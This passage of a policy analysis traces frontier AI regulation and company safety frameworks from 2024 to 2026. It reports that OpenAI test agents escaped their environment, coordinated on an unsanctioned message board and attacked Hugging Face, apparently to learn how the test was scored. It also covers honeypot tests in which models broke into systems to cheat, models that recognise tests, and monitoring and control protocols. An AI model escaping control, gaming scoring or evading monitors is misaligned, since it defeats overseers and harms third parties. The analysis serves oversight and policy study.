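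OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In October it sent formal requests. The Commission has also asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

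It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this excludes both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which covers the whole life of a model, including its development. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code, so the companies' voluntary commitments may cover more than the law does. A broad exemption would leave a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a model can escape from a laboratory before it goes on the market.

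After heavy lobbying for a simpler law, the EU amended the Act with the AI Omnibus. This package postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on extreme risks started on time. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists one addition, a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Before the package passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delays did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

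### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is a second binding law with a compute threshold. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European level, and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Unlike the Code, the Act doesn't list risks that developers must assess. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is very little for a large developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

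## California and New York: from a vetoed safety bill to disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, before any of the duties in the EU's AI Act applied, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety policies and follow them.

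### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If 10^18 operations cost $1, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, which then covers only runs of more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The cost condition would have kept the bill from covering more start-ups every year, but it would also have exempted new models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024.

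Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and what others might do by modifying the model. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.

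The bill's central provision would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could have used such a model internally only to train and evaluate it. No official would have had to approve a release, so this was not a licensing system. The state would have had to argue in court that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

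To judge that, a court could have compared a company's protocol with those of other companies developing similarly powerful models. A company whose precautions fell behind its rivals' would have had a weaker defence, so the better voluntary frameworks might gradually have become a legal standard for everyone.

The bill also would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2026 and a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute threshold. The Attorney General could have sought damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations.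 For a model with $500 million in training compute costs, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

### Sponsors, opponents and the veto

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power and was interested in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. The bill's text does not mention extinction, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The risk of extinction was clearly one reason for the bill,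 and probably the main one for at least one sponsor.

Wiener made a more modest case, calling the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write the large companies' existing commitments into law (ASIS International, *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*). This was partly true, because in Seoul three months earlier the companies had promised not to develop or release models whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. But SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a risk was unreasonable even if the company found it acceptable, and no company had agreed to that.

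OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier. Anthropic criticised an early version of the bill, got some of the changes it wanted, and concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill.

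The strongest objection concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and others warned that developers would stop publishing weights if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. The bill required only reasonable care, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. A developer might well have withheld its weights rather than let a court decide. The bill's supporters could reply that nobody should publish the weights of a model able to help cause mass casualties.

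Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

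Newsom was right that compute is a crude measure of danger, but the obvious remedy is to cover more models, which the bill's opponents wanted even less. His point about where AI is used applies better to systems that screen job applicants than to a general-purpose model, which a thief or terrorist can use in any setting. The demand for evidence raises what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm.

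### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help California develop a better approach. She led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

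One of the group's examples was the tobacco industry, which had known for years from its own research that smoking was dangerous and had kept this from the public. The experts wanted outsiders to see what AI companies knew about their models, and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and test results, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.

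Disclosure offered a compromise in the dispute over SB 1047, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that the public should know the test results. Disclosure would also produce some of the evidence that Newsom had found missing. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added a duty to publish safety protocols. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have given him "the green light".

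The legislature then removed most of the bill's verification requirements. The July version would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the California State Assembly, by September legislators had dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

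### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

The law keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and drops the cost condition, but most of its duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Revenue can understate a developer's resources, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors but has few customers can train a frontier model without having to write a safety framework.

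A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, according to the text published by AGORA. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its overseers. The law does not specify what a good approach would be.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are confidential, so companies can be franker, but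 the public must rely on the office to notice problems.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone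 who reports through it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly covers violations of law, so it may not protect someone who reports conduct that is very dangerous but legal.

### The duties that disappeared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
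| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to carry it out | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses outsiders |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on the risks | Employees responsible for dealing with the risks |
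| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duties |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 contains some duties that SB 1047 lacked, including the transparency reports, the confidential summaries on internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main change is that SB 53 does not have the state decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

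SB 1047 and SB 53 also define incidents differently. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that can help design pathogens, the company would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt, when the report would be of little use. The same condition applies to loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident even if nobody has been harmed, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

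By November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, wanted stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing as well as risk assessments.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path in six months, without a veto. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the bill forbade the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of its text with that of California's law. She signed the bill that December after Bores and Gounardes agreed to amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026.

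| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
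| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Takes effect | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained a specialised office that can write further rules. That office may matter more than the fines, since SB 53 relies on an emergency agency and an Attorney General who both have many other duties. But neither state kept its proposed ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, the country's two main state laws on frontier AI will both rely on policies that companies write for themselves.

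### How a company can lawfully weaken its framework

Under both laws, the state can act against a company that fails to publish or follow its framework. American privacy law has worked in much the same way for decades. Most companies have no general federal duty to protect customers' data, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Companies responded by writing privacy policies that promised little.

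A reasonable argument for doing this with AI is that legislators don't know where to set a threshold for biological risk, and any number they wrote into law would soon be out of date. Under SB 53, a company can no longer abandon its framework altogether or break it quietly. It can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

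Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model that raises novices' success rate in a biological weapons trial by more than 10 percentage points. In February 2027, a new model raises the rate by 12 points. The company has two options:

1. It releases the model on 28 February under the existing limit. It has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.
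2. It raises the limit to 15 points on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It publishes the new framework on 31 March, explaining that competitors' models already give similar help. It appears to have broken no rule.

The model and the danger are the same in both cases. The transparency report, due on 2 March, has to summarise the test results, so an alert reader might notice that the result of 12 exceeds the published limit of 10. But the company can wait another 29 days to explain the new limit, while people are already using the model. A court might hold that a new limit doesn't count until the company has published it, but the law does not say so. Nor does it say what makes a justification adequate, so the company can give bad reasons as long as it doesn't lie about them.

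SB 1047 would have made it much riskier for a developer to raise its limit. An unreasonable risk would still have been unreasonable under the new limit, and a court could have compared that limit with those of other developers.

A company may not even need to change its framework if the wording is loose enough. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied with SB 53 and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a company can settle such a dispute by explaining what it meant, the duty to follow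 its framework is weak.

### California sues OpenAI under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It was the state's first major case against a frontier developer over loss of control. Bonta had already opened an investigation and demanded documents, as he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the company answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

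The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's 1872 public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

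OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations are unproven. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a better reason to sue them too than to leave OpenAI alone.

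The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 provides for fines but not court orders, and Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The attack also may not have been a critical safety incident, since nobody is known to have been injured. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

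The fines in the suit could be small or very large. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant, and Bonta is suing both OpenAI's foundation and its commercial arm. If a judge counted 80 incidents once against each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can also count misleading statements, and OpenAI makes statements to hundreds of millions of people.

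Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They seek court orders over a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves have lost money or property.

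### Federal attempts to override the states

The companies have long preferred a single federal law to state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the attempt, and Congress left the provision out.

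President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would override state rules on AI development.

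SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept reports made under federal incident rules in place of those its own rules require, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. This would help companies that dislike reporting to several governments, but only if federal rules exist. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would again be bound mainly by their own promises. A federal law aimed only at state AI rules might not stop Bonta's suit, though, because the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law apply to every kind of business.

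The Constitution may be a greater threat to disclosure laws. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. As Sokhansanj explains, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First. The case is now on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports California, expects it to influence future transparency laws elsewhere. SB 53 is less exposed to the Fifth Amendment argument because it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. It could be more vulnerable to the First Amendment argument, since a company's opinion of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe is much more contentious than a list of data sources.

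## Company frameworks put to the test, 2025 and 2026

California, New York and the European Union all rely on frameworks that companies write and apply themselves. How much protection these frameworks give depends on what a company does when a model reaches a threshold that the company set before its promise required it to give anything up.

### Anthropic turns on its third safety level

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had gone above ASL-2. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic said it was adding the safeguards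 as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

The main safeguards against misuse were classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous chemistry and biology content. To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic required more than one person to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The speed limit works because weights are large. If they fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

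The threshold changed the conditions of the release but did not stop it, largely because of an October 2024 revision to Anthropic's policy. The original policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The revision required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, so an ambiguous result counted against the model.

Other revisions made the policy easier to comply with. In its log of changes, Anthropic admitted to four lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, for example, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the promised sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had made its models much more dangerous, which is plausible. But it dealt with these two lapses by extending the allowed interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer.

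Anthropic changed its framework twice more shortly before it released Opus 4. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, because dangerous abilities did not fall into neat levels. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking the public version. That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was adjusting the standard to fit the security it had.

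Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had also left a safeguard, its biological weapons classifiers, off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, about 400,000 a day. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, so the danger was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of exchanges. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure, in a kind of report that its policy had not required before 2026.

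### OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrite their rules

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, replacing four risk ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to other policies. The most disputed addition allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

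These conditions make the exception better, because the public would at least learn that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met.

Google DeepMind added risks that its first framework had left out. In February 2025, it described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out how to get around human control. At the first level, the company proposed having an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. At the second, the model could reason in ways the monitor would miss, and the company said it was still researching what to do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed a similar risk from its framework five months earlier.

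Google DeepMind's early warnings also had some effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the one for cyberattacks in 2025, the company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. It kept the model on sale, which its framework allowed because an early warning is meant to come before a model reaches the dangerous level.

### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy backed this commitment with a promise to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

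Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that promise. The policy now lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do in one column, and those it thinks the whole industry should take in another. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states of the industry-wide precautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

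The columns differ greatly. If a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer, whichever company that is, have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing it. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of dangerous request. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still fall short of what it thinks would keep the risk reliably low.

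Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone, since a RAND study had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

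All three reasons stem from the race between AI developers. Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the original idea and later joined Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, and had contained a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

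Many people did get that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on in making important decisions. He expected the new document to have some influence on the company, but saw flexibility as the document's basic design principle.

Karnofsky is right about the text of the old policy, but its exceptions covered cases where rivals were already creating serious danger. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation of a careful developer pausing while reckless ones advanced "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because it expected to need the exception, before any threshold had forced it to choose. Siméon Campos and Connor Leahy had predicted in 2023 that companies would loosen their promises when these became burdensome, and Anthropic did so slightly before that point.

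### Goals, reports and promises that depend on rivals

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chooses its own goals and mostly grades itself, so an early success may reflect hard work or a modest goal, though it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would reach this one.

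Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted. The report discloses much more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk still includes "existential threats", which OpenAI removed from its definition in 2025.

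The chief executive and another senior official decide whether a risk report is adequate. If they want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too, and the report must acknowledge how high the overall risk is.

A few promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

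- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, it will match their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

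Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, one careful and one reckless, are about to build such models, and Anthropic has no clear lead. Neither promise applies, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires all competitors to be careful. A single reckless company is then enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about races, but it means the duty disappears in the situation that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman considered most dangerous.

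### A delay that no threshold required

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It delayed general access to models of this class while it worked on safeguards against misuse.

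This was a bigger sacrifice than anything the company had done to comply with ASL-3, and its policy did not require it. Version 3.4 of the policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. On 2 April, Anthropic had revised the policy to clarify that the company could still pause in cases the policy did not mention.

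The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a valuable product for safety reasons. It also weakens the case for written thresholds, since the most costly precaution of the period came from managers' judgement. But outsiders cannot rely on that judgement. Anthropic had set no threshold for hacking, so it had no published standard for when the delay should end and would have broken no promise by skipping it.

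### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, some of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

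Fortune (2026) reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

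This was a temporary loss of control, and OpenAI's framework had done little to prevent it. The framework requires safeguards for models rated High mainly before release, and requires them throughout development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, and these models caused the damage during a test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not been using them in the test.

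OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. These first measures were among the most drastic any company had taken. OpenAI took them because of an accident, before any test result had reached a written threshold.

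### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

The threshold came into play a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

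- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company now required stronger isolation for untrusted code and monitored every use of Astra with tools. Classifiers examined the model's internal activity at each token and passed suspicious cases to slower, more capable investigators. If a case looked like a serious security breach, an alarm went to the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

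Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, a substantial amount for a company that is short of chips. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing something, and the deadline for intervening is 30 minutes after that, so up to an hour could pass before anyone has to act. These limits are not very reassuring, because fast agents can do a great deal even in 30 minutes.

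OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, under the new security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of attacks on known flaws, and experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release as GPT-6 Astra.

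OpenAI gave the public a restricted version of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the model's most advanced hacking features at first. OpenAI planned to extend these to more people who defend computer systems. When testers tried to trick the public version into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate was almost four-fifths lower, but an attacker needs only one success, so much still depends on the classifiers and account monitoring that back up the refusals.

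OpenAI also built a honeypot test based on the July attack. It gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had focused on this kind of behaviour when training Astra. A model might also learn to recognise such tests, a problem that Bengio and colleagues had already reported in other models.

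### Astra under the rules of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's definition of a critical hacking ability hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so the same model can be judged by both sets of rules.

| | Beta framework, December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Allowed only if the risk after safeguards is high or below | Must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Delayed its largest run until 28 August but continued smaller ones under stricter controls |
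| Release | Allowed only if the risk after safeguards is medium or below | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Released the model on 3 September with restricted hacking features |
| Dangerous releases by rivals | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Did not use the exception to justify the release |

OpenAI probably complied with the 2025 rule on training, though that depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, the smaller training runs were allowed only if OpenAI had already specified the right safeguards, and it was still working on some of them. If it began with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI had safeguards by then but had restarted the largest run four days earlier. The framework should have specified which date counts. Anthropic's policy was clearer on this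 point in 2025, when doubt was enough to require ASL-3.

The 2023 rule on release would have been much harder to satisfy. OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards reduced a critical risk by two grades, to medium. For the public version, it could have pointed to the refusals, classifiers and monitoring, but 8.5 percent of attempts to trick the model still succeeded, which would have made the argument difficult. The testers' version would have been even harder to justify, because its purpose was to provide advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI might have argued that screening the testers was itself a safeguard. Read literally, though, the beta rules would probably have delayed the release beyond September.

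The 2025 wording sets no fixed grade that a model must reach after safeguards. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it decided that Astra's did. An outsider who disagrees has no fixed threshold to cite. One advantage of the looser wording is that it lets OpenAI consider the benefit to defenders, who can use such a model to repair flaws. A rule that ignores this benefit might leave them worse off once attackers have similar tools.

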